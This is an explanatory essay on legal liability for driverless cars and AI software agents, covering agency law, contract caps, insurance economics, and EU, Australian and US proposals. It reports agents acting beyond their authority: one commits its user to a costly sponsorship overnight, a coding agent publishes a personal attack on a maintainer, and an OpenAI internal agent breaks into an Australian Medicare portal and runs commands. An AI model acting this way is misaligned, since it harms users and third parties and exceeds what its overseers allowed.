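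The Chinese rule applies only while the automation is on. Zheng Fei warns that carmakers could deactivate the system or tamper with it after an accident to avoid liability, and wants clearer rules on how long they must keep data. If a system switched itself off one second before impact, its maker could argue that the rule didn't apply, even if nobody had designed the system to avoid liability. American crash reporting avoids this problem by counting any crash in which the automation was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. A liability law could use a similar window and require the carmaker to prove that the human caused the crash after taking over.

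### Objections from both sides

A carmaker could reasonably object that if it answers for everything that happens within 30 seconds of a handover, it will sometimes pay for the mistake of a driver who took the wheel in good time and then steered into a lorry. It might respond by making the system give up control much earlier, whenever the road looked slightly difficult. That would mean more handovers, and each of them carries some risk.

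Lawyers for injured people would worry more about access to evidence. iChongqing points out that after a Level 3 crash in China, the carmaker that built the system also controls the data, so a user may struggle to dispute the company's account if it says its records look normal and refuses to release the raw sensor data. The draft helps by letting traffic police retrieve data for an investigation, but it gives the user no right to see it.

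Victims may also want an explanation as well as money. In Britain, the insurer could pay a bereaved family promptly and then settle privately with the manufacturer, without anyone having to explain the crash to the family in court. The user would be immune, and the company would have committed no offence under the 2024 Act if its safety information was accurate and complete. The family would have to rely on the government's inspectors for an explanation, or hope that prosecutors could prove corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross breach of the company's duty of care.

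The immunity also protects only people in cars that can drive safely without anyone watching. Uber's car in Tempe needed watching, so Rafaela Vasquez would have been an ordinary driver under the British Act, and prosecutors could have charged her much as they did in Arizona.

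## Who answers when a software agent causes harm?

A driverless car has a number plate, a keeper and usually an insurer, so a legislature can decide in advance whether the keeper or the insurer pays. A software agent needs none of these, and in most cases no authority has to approve it before it goes on sale. It may also act through its user's email account, so recipients may not know they are dealing with software.

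Several companies are usually involved when a software agent causes harm. Suppose a shop uses an agent to order stock. One company trained the language model, another built the application around it, and a third runs the payment service the agent uses. The shop deployed the agent, and an employee typed the instruction. The shop or the employee may also have chosen what the agent can do without asking for approval, whereas a robotaxi passenger does not decide when the car may brake. No single party can make the agent safe, so it makes sense to divide the duties according to what each one controls.

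| Party | What it controls | What it could fairly answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Training and testing of the model | Dangerous tendencies that it missed through poor testing, or knew about and did not disclose |
| Application builder | Permissions, approval screens, the log, the off switch | An agent that can make serious commitments without asking anyone |
| Tool provider | What a connected service lets an agent do | Limits that don't work, or access that nobody can trace or withdraw |
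| Business that deploys the agent | Its tasks, its accounts, the staff who watch it | Access that the task did not need, or warnings that staff ignored |
| User | The instruction and any optional permissions | Terms that the user saw clearly and approved |

Software agents mostly cause financial harm, although they can also damage data and reputations. Compensation for financial harm is harder to get because negligence and product liability law protect people's bodies and property much more readily than their money. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, for example, doesn't cover purely financial losses.

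### A sponsorship deal made overnight

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) examines a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a sponsorship deal that would cost 24,000 Swiss francs, or roughly $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

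The other side could sue Heyneman for the 24,000 francs, and the outcome would depend on whether the agent had bound him to a contract. If he lost, he could sue the agent's developer to recover the money, and that outcome would depend on who was at fault. To decide fault, a court would want to see the instruction, the approvals, the spending limit and the log. The table gives invented facts that would help each side.

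| Evidence | Facts that would help Heyneman | Facts that would help the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | He asked only for a speaking slot or meetings | He told the agent to get him in at any price |
| Approval screen | The agent never showed him the terms | A screen showed the price, and he pressed "approve" |
| Spending limit | He could not set one, or the agent got round it | He had raised it to 50,000 francs |
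| Log | The agent accepted the deal while he was logged out | He opened the draft agreement before the agent accepted it |

The instruction that the newspaper reported favours Heyneman, since few people who ask for meetings expect a five-figure bill. But sponsorship is one way to get onto a conference programme, and Yao concedes that ordinary language about what someone authorised can point both ways. Yao therefore proposes four questions that a court could answer from the log:

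1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act, as means to an end?
3. Was the act within the permissions that the agent had?
4. Did the agent do something irreversible, legally significant, harmful to others or outside the user's usual environment without asking first?

In the Davos case, the answer to the first two questions is probably yes, because the agent seems to have bought the sponsorship to get its user into the event. Yao would treat the deal as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. If an agent started pursuing a different goal, a rule harsher on the developer would apply.

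A limit on Heyneman's payment card might not have helped, because the agent did its damage by promising to pay, which it could do in a message without using the card. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can ask for approval before they edit files, run commands or use the network, which are the steps most likely to damage a computer. Sending an email is technically trivial, so an approval system designed around technical risk could allow it. Yao wants developers to base approval requirements on an act's legal and financial consequences, so that the agent would have to describe the sponsorship and wait for approval.

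Too many approval requests would defeat their purpose. If an agent asks 60 times a day, a user who spends ten minutes a day on the requests has ten seconds for each, which is not long enough to review a sponsorship agreement. Yao accepts that users may get into the habit of approving requests without reading them, and that nobody has yet tested the proposed safeguards on real users.

The company that may have to pay usually controls the log. Yao would let a court treat a poor log as evidence of a defective design, or require the company to prove that it was not at fault. This would remove much of the advantage companies now gain from keeping no record. Even a complete log may not reveal which step mattered, as Mahale's four-step example showed.

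### What agency law offers

The law of agency deals with people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals). A principal is bound by a contract that the agent makes with actual authority, which comes from the principal's instructions. The principal is also bound if the agent had apparent authority, meaning that the principal's conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent could make the contract. A principal can also adopt an unauthorised contract afterwards.

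Heyneman's instruction probably did not give the agent actual authority for the sponsorship. Apparent authority is a bigger danger to users like him. If the agent wrote from his own email address and signed with his name, the businessman could reasonably have thought Heyneman had agreed. If the agent had introduced itself as an AI assistant, the businessman would have had more reason to check.

American contract law can also bind a user without calling the software an agent in this sense. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract between their users even if no person knew about or reviewed what the programs did. The Act treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, which is sensible for an ordering system that does exactly what its owner set it up to do.

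In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a dispute over trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The trading platform had reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. The court examined what the programmer had known when writing the program, and held the platform in breach of contract. It could rely on the programmer's knowledge because the program followed fixed rules. A programmer who builds an agent on a language model doesn't decide the terms it will offer, so a court would learn much less about the Davos deal from the programmer's state of mind.

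Agency law also fits software badly because it assumes that the agent can be sued. A human agent who falsely claims authority is usually liable to the person misled. Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods, but the contractor is. An employer is not liable for what an employee does on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes, but the victim can still sue the employee. Software has no money and is not a legal person, so a court that excused the user on any of these grounds might leave the victim with nobody to sue.

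Yao would put the developer, or the business that deployed the agent, in the missing person's place. A user who sets a goal and leaves the methods to the agent is like someone who hires a contractor, so responsibility for dangerous methods should pass to whoever built or deployed the agent without adequate limits. Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal for another to an employee on a frolic, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect in that case.

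These are reasonable results, but American courts may not reach them when the only loss is money. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer could not sue under product liability when a product damaged only itself, and had to rely on contract or warranty. Many state courts apply similar rules to purely financial losses. Heyneman's lawyer would probably have to look for a broken promise or a misleading statement by the developer.

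### The defence that California removed

California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

A tribunal in British Columbia had already rejected a similar excuse without relying on a special law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called this "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

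Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The law does not create a new right to compensation or specify which company in the chain pays.

In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published an article attacking him personally after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had let it fix bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog, reportedly with little instruction, and had not reviewed the article. Under AB 316, the operator could not use the defense that the agent had written the article alone. But the operator could still argue that a personal attack was unforeseeable, and the agent's developer could argue that the operator had given the agent too much freedom.

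Liability would depend heavily on how a court framed foreseeability. The court could ask whether anyone could have predicted that particular article, which nobody could, or whether it was predictable that an agent with a blog and no editor might eventually publish something false about a real person, which it was. Some legal scholars favour the broader question. Yao takes their point seriously but replies that it shows only that somebody had a duty to be careful, not how to divide the blame between the operator and the developer.

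### How contracts pass the loss along

Companies often divide losses between themselves long before a court does. Suppose a travel firm's agent books the wrong dates for a large group and the firm loses $200,000. The application builder's contract limits its liability to the fees that the firm paid in the past year, which came to $30,000. The builder has a similar contract with the model developer, to which it paid $6,000. If each company recovers as much as its contract allows, the loss ends up like this:

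| Company | Loss or payment to a customer | Recovered from its supplier | Final cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel firm | $200,000 | $30,000 | $170,000 |
| Application builder | $30,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Model developer | $6,000 | None | $6,000 |

The model developer pays 3% of the loss even if its model was entirely at fault. Such limits are common in software contracts, and they are defensible. A company that charges $6,000 can't insure every customer's business without charging much more, and the travel firm knows better than its suppliers how much a wrong booking could cost. But the limit gives the developer, which is best placed to fix the model, little financial reason to do so unless customers leave.

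Individuals can recover even less. Someone who pays $20 a month for an agent, under a contract that caps liability at a year's fees, could recover at most $240, which is less than 1% of the price of the Davos sponsorship.

Payment law may not protect customers either. In the United States, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A customer who gives an agent a card number to buy a train ticket, and finds that it has bought a first-class flight, may therefore have to argue with the card company over whether the agent had authority under agency law. For debit cards, a payment generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made it, until the customer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised. Both rules were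 written for people who borrow a card, and it is unclear how they apply to a program.

Legislatures have limited the use of contracts to exclude liability, mainly to protect people from physical harm. Companies cannot contract out of their liability to injured people under the EU product directive, and English law does not let a business exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury. A term that excludes liability for financial loss is more likely to be valid, though English courts can refuse to enforce it if it is unfair to a consumer or, in a business's standard terms, unreasonable.

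### Should users bear the risk of the permissions they choose?

There is a good case for leaving some of these losses with users. A user who lets an agent spend money without asking saves time, and knows better than the developer how much a mistake would hurt. Someone who sets a $500 spending limit has in effect decided that a $400 mistake is tolerable. If developers had to pay for every bad purchase, they would make their agents ask about everything, or charge careful customers more to cover the losses of careless ones.

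Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, make a related argument about whether a platform, such as an online shop, may stop a customer's agent from using the customer's account. If the platform can shut agents out at will, customers and agent companies will invest less in making them work well. But they don't want to leave the decision entirely to users, because some of the harm from an agent's mistakes falls on the platform, other customers or whoever the agent deals with, rather than on the agent's provider.

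They propose certification as a compromise. A platform would have to admit any agent that met set requirements, such as clear user authorisation that can be withdrawn, auditable records, and limits on traffic and data. It could refuse all others. The economic model supporting this proposal uses illustrative numbers, so it does not show how large the benefits would be in practice.

A permission is also a poor basis for blame if the user did not understand it. Yao would hold a waiver against a user only if it was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. Someone who allows an agent to "send replies autonomously" has not agreed to let it invent accusations about a third party. On this view, the user in the $500 example bears the loss from the $400 mistake, but the developer bears the loss if the agent got around the limit. That seems a fair way to divide losses between user and developer,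 but it does not help a stranger, such as the software maintainer, who never chose any settings.

### The Medicare portal breach

In the best-documented case of harm to a stranger, OpenAI was running an agent internally, with no outside user. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

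In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia inbox for public tip-offs about a "security vulnerability". It explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or passwords.

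Staff at Services Australia first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach. The company took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it. Under a 15-day reporting deadline like the one in the EU's AI Act, the email would have been due by late August. The deadline would not have made OpenAI discover the breach sooner, because that depended on how closely the company watched its agents.

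The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, responded quickly once he knew of the breach. He described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). On 24 September, Combs reported that Albanese had promised legal consequences (*OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In early October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

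Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported in November that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties for the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Albanese did not directly answer a journalist who asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law.

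The difficulty may have been proving a guilty state of mind. One of Australia's main computer offences, unauthorised access to restricted data, requires that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI has said that the breach was unintentional. Australian law can sometimes attribute a state of mind to a company because of its culture, so a prosecution was conceivable but would have been hard to win. A claim for compensation would have been worth little. Albanese called the direct effects minor, and OpenAI could have pointed out that the portal was insecure.

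On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. One is to consider a criminal offence for companies that develop a model that causes harm, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery.

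Prosecutors would then no longer have to show that anyone at OpenAI expected a break-in. The trial would focus on precautions, including why an agent without the usual safeguards could reach live government websites and why it took weeks to notice what the agent had done. The court could answer such questions using test results, release approvals and monitoring logs.

The government also plans a regulator that could fine companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. It has now published the full *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* by the prime minister's department (PM&C), which it had at first withheld, Albanese suggested, for reasons of national security. The review criticises the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure. It also finds that the government's own procedures, designed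 for malicious attacks, were not suited to recognising an incident like this one.

By early December 2026 none of this was law. The government intends to introduce its AI bill in 2027, and the review recommends only that officials "consider" the new offence. Criminal laws rarely apply to earlier conduct, so OpenAI is unlikely to answer for the June breach under any law Parliament passes.

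## Which proposals would close the remaining gaps?

A person harmed by a software agent may find that no law gives them a claim, or that the only company they can sue has no money. Most of the proposed remedies are older than AI, although making the machine itself a legal person would be new. Legislatures already use strict liability for explosives, compulsory insurance for cars and compensation funds for vaccines, and they license the engineers who design bridges.

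Some of these remedies could pay every victim in full and still give companies no reason to prevent the next accident.

### Why a company with little to lose skips precautions

Suppose a firm's product has a 1% chance each year of causing harm of 1,000, and a precaution costing 5 would remove the risk. The expected harm is 1% of 1,000, or 10, so the precaution is worth taking. A rich firm that has to pay for all the harm will take it, because it spends 5 to save 10.

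If the firm has assets of 50, it cannot lose more than 50, whatever a court orders. Its expected loss is 1% of 50, or 0.5, so it skips the precaution. If the accident happens, the victims share 50 and bear the other 950. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Larger awards don't solve it, because the firm already cannot pay the full damages.

Now suppose the law requires the firm to insure against the full 1,000. If the insurer can check whether the firm took the precaution, it will charge about 10 without it and almost nothing with it, leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit. The firm again has a reason to spend 5 on the precaution, because this saves it about 10 in premiums.

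| Arrangement | Firm's expected cost without the precaution | With the precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability, and the firm can pay 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Liability, and the firm has only 50 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Compulsory insurance, priced on care | 10 | 5 |
| Compulsory insurance at one price for everyone | 10 | 15 |
| Fund to which 100 such firms contribute equally | 10 | 14.9 |

The 100 firms would cause one accident a year on average, so each would pay 10 into the fund. If one of them took the precaution, the fund's expected cost would fall by 10, but that firm's share would fall by only 0.1.

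On the same figures, the poor firm will not buy full insurance unless the law requires it, because its expected cost would rise from 0.5 to 5. A low compulsory minimum doesn't help much. With cover of 100, skipping the precaution costs the firm 1.5 (1 in premiums and 0.5 in its own expected losses), far less than the 5 it would spend on the precaution. The precaution becomes the cheaper choice only when cover exceeds 450.

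The general proposals differ in the gap they would narrow and the conduct they would reward.

| Proposal | Gap it would narrow | Who pays | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | Liability, where fault is hard to prove | Developer or operator | Any precaution that prevents harm |
| Compulsory insurance | Liability, where the culprit has no money | Companies, through premiums | Precautions that the insurer can check |
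| Compensation fund | Liability, where nobody can find or sue the culprit | The whole industry, or taxpayers | Very little, if everyone contributes equally |
| Legal personality | Liability, where no person or company is at fault | The machine's fund, which its owner fills | Keeping the fund small |
| Licensed engineers | Culpability and active responsibility | The engineer, who can lose a career | Refusing to approve unsafe work |

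### Strict liability, and for whom

A negligence rule would also work for the rich firm if the court found out about the precaution. Strict liability makes more difference when the court cannot find out, or when a careful firm still causes some harm. If the precaution only reduced the chance of an accident to 0.2%, the remaining expected harm would be 2 a year. Victims would bear that harm under negligence, while strict liability would shift it to the firm and give the firm a reason to look for a second precaution that no court had thought of.

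In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability on the operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and caps of €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage. An operator is easier to find than a developer, and decides where and how often to use the system. But operators cannot retrain the system, so the developer will have a reason to improve it only if operators can recover their losses from the developer or will pay more for a safer product. The operator of a software agent may also be a private individual, and one large claim could ruin them.

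The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), model legislation from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would put the duty on *developers*. It covers only the largest general-purpose models and only catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Under the full bill, victims could recover without proving "negligence, defect, or absence of human control". If several developers contributed to the model, victims could claim full compensation from any one of them. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and a contract could not make them cover the developer's losses.

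The Institute argues that building such models is as hazardous as blasting, that a few companies control the evidence victims need, and that those companies use contracts to shift the risk onto smaller firms. The second argument is the strongest, and it applies equally to smaller accidents, which the bill leaves to existing law. If a model caused 99 deaths in a year and none of the other harms the bill lists, the bill would not help the victims' families.

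A developer is also most likely to run out of money after a catastrophe. The bill's summary lists no insurance requirement, so a small developer could be in the same position as the firm with assets of 50. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. This would reward careful testing before publication, but it might also deter developers from publishing at all, since they cannot take the weights back.

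### Insurance, if anyone will sell it

An insurer that sets premiums by how careful a company is acts as a private inspector. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured, when boilers often exploded. An insurer of autonomous delivery vans could ask for the safety case, the release approvals and the incident reports, and charge more if nobody had tested the latest detector at night. Companies would then have a financial reason to keep records that they might otherwise see as evidence against them in a lawsuit.

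Insurance rewards careful companies only if the insurer can distinguish them from careless ones. Insurers usually learn to do this from past claims, but AI has produced few, and a developer may replace its model before a year's claims have come in. An insurer that cannot tell the companies apart may charge them all the same premium.

A more serious problem is that many customers may depend on one model. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If they all use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims, worth $10 billion, in the other. Claims average $100 million a year in both cases, but only the first is ordinary business for an insurer.

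Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy. Others have begun selling cover specifically for AI failures, though this market is young. Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade association, has opposed compulsory cover for AI, partly because insurers lack the data to price it. If a legislature required cover that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban the product.

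American nuclear reactor operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, all of them must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at that amount. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how the others run their reactors. Frontier AI developers could form a similar pool, although they would first have to agree on how much risk each one adds.

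### Compensation funds

A fund is most useful when there is nobody to sue. In Britain the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers pay for, compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. Similarly, if a software agent harms someone while acting through stolen accounts and nobody can establish who started it, neither strict liability nor insurance would help the victim.

Funds can also keep a valuable product on sale. In the mid-1980s several American vaccine makers stopped production amid lawsuits. Congress then created a no-fault scheme, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, which has paid more than $5 billion since 1988. Careful and careless manufacturers pay the same tax, but that matters less for vaccines because a regulator checks each product closely before sale. Most software agents get no such check, so a flat levy on their makers would compensate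 victims without making the agents safer.

### Electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider options for robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Robots with this status would be responsible for repairing the damage they caused. Supporters thought victims would then know whom to sue even when nobody could trace a machine's actions to a human mistake.

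In an open letter in April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal to give robots legal status. They thought it overestimated what robots could do and was influenced too much by science fiction, and they rejected the claim that it was impossible to prove who was liable. They also argued that no legal model fitted, because a status like a human being's would give robots rights such as dignity and pay, while one like a company's or a trust's would require people to direct the robot.

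The economic example raises another objection. A robot has only the money somebody gives it, so a fleet company that could register each van as a person with assets of 50 would become the firm that skips precautions. The law could require the van to carry full insurance, but then the insurance would be protecting the victim, and the legislature could require the company to carry it without making the van a person. Parliament dropped the idea in 2020, concluding in its resolution on AI liability that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. The Future of Life Institute's model bill expressly rules it out.

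### Licensing the engineer who signs

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, suggested in 2019 that governments consider licensing the developers of high-risk AI, as they license doctors and lawyers. Licensing would not compensate anyone, but it would give individual developers more to lose than the firm has. Bankruptcy protects a company's owners from debts larger than its assets, but it would not restore an engineer's right to practise.

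Other branches of engineering already work this way. In September 2018 an overpressurised gas network caused fires and explosions in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, killing one person. The NTSB found that no licensed professional engineer had reviewed the plans, which omitted a critical safety step. Massachusetts soon required a licensed engineer to approve such work.

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Examiners would also struggle to decide what every licensed engineer should know about learned systems, because the methods change quickly.

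A licensed engineer could also become a moral crumple zone, signing off on a release date that executives had chosen. To avoid this, the engineer would need the same independence and protection as a company's official critic, plus the power to stop a release. Britain's nominated person for automated vehicles bears a similar personal responsibility, but only for the safety information that a company gives the government.

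### Does liability slow innovation?

The best evidence comes from other industries, and it points in both directions.

In a 1993 study, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers facing different liability costs. At the average cost, liability raised research and development spending, relative to sales, by 15%. At very high costs, it reduced innovation. A plausible explanation is that moderate liability makes companies invest in safer products, while extreme liability makes them abandon products. But the study compared firms with one another rather than following them through a change in the law, so other differences between the firms may account for some of the effect.

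Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied how lawsuits against a supplier affected patenting of medical implants. Vitek, a small company whose jaw implants had failed in many patients, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that after the lawsuits, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. Patents for the polymers themselves did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of such materials from most of these claims.

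An earlier study by the same pair found the opposite effect. When American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors in those states patented fewer medical devices. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may be less willing to pay for equipment that makes treatment safer.

Neither result transfers directly to AI. A company that sells a general-purpose model might withdraw from medicine or transport, as DuPont did, if those uses brought in little revenue and many lawsuits. But a model developer's training determines much of what an agent does, whereas DuPont did not decide how a jaw implant worked. So there is more reason to protect the supplier of a simple image library than the developer of the model that broke into a website.

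### Europe's abandoned directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside its new product liability law. The directive would have helped people who had to prove fault, such as the woman suing the fleet company over its missed cleaning, but it would not have introduced strict liability. She would have had to show that the depot had been careless, that this had probably affected the output of the van's detector, and that the output had led to her injury. The court would then have presumed that the carelessness had caused the output, unless the fleet company disproved it. For high-risk systems, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence.

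The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes this as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal on different grounds, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. The AI Act and the revised product law already covered some aspects of liability, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

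Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued earlier that month that fines punish companies without compensating victims, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove.

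On the centre-right, the Swedish member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. In Kokalari's view, Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the world's rules, and its developers are already falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology work, has also repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient to deal with autonomous agents, as Jahangir (2026) noted in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

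The split does not follow party lines exactly. For example, the German conservative Axel Voss proposed international inspections modelled on those for nuclear energy, along with mandatory testing, incident reporting and liability.

Van Sparrentak's comparison with a phone charger works less well for products on sale, because the new product law already treats software much like one. The harder case is an agent that escapes during testing. It may not count as a product on the market or in service, and Europe's new rules do not compensate a company whose systems it damages. Benifei is also right about fines. Kokalari can fairly ask for time to see how the AI Act works, but the Act is not a compensation scheme, and waiting will not change that. On competitiveness, the 2022 text would have made fault easier to prove without making careful companies liable, so I expect it would have cost them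 less than a strict liability law.

### Washington's competing bills

The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts warn that American law may not cover agents that go rogue. If it does not, the policy relies on claims that victims would lose. California's AB 316 removes one defence, but a victim still needs a valid claim.

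Several bills would create or strengthen such claims. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced one that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Senators who favour this approach argue that it would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Criminal liability can deter managers whose company has too little money to fear a lawsuit. How often prosecutors could use it would depend on what state of mind they had to prove, and that requirement was probably the obstacle in Australia after the Medicare breach. Hawley's call for new regulation is at odds with much of the Republican party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators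 debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Those third parties include people who have no contract with anyone involved, such as the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in an article.

#### Product liability or a safe harbour

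The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would apply product liability to AI systems in general. People could sue a developer over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. In a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors argue that this would make safety a priority in design without stopping companies from innovating.

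Two of its provisions address problems that other bills often miss. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business that deployed the system would have to pay in its place and could then try to recover the money. Deployers would therefore have a reason to avoid suppliers with assets of 50, or to require them to carry insurance. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system. The travel firm that could recover only $30,000 of its $200,000 loss might then recover more, though its supplier would probably raise its prices.

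A less convincing provision would apply the law to harm that happened before it passed. This might compensate more victims, but it cannot deter past carelessness. The bill's definition of an AI system is also very broad. It includes static statistical models, so it could cover a simple spreadsheet forecast.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed nearly the reverse in the RISE Act of 2025. The bill would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI that professionals use, in exchange for publishing information about its training data, tests, limitations, known failures and instructions to the model. Developers would have to update this information within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw. According to VentureBeat, those that missed the deadline or behaved recklessly would lose the protection, while doctors and lawyers would keep their existing duties to patients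 and clients.

The RISE Act would reward disclosure, which ordinary negligence law often discourages, but it would leave some victims worse off. A patient already has no negligence claim against a doctor who reasonably relied on a program like AI Clinician, and under the Act might have none against the developer either. A better law would give the developer some benefit for disclosure, such as a cap on punitive damages, and preserve the patient's claim for compensation.

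#### The SAFE AI Act

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but victims could lose stronger state protections, and they would still have to prove that a company had breached its federal duty.

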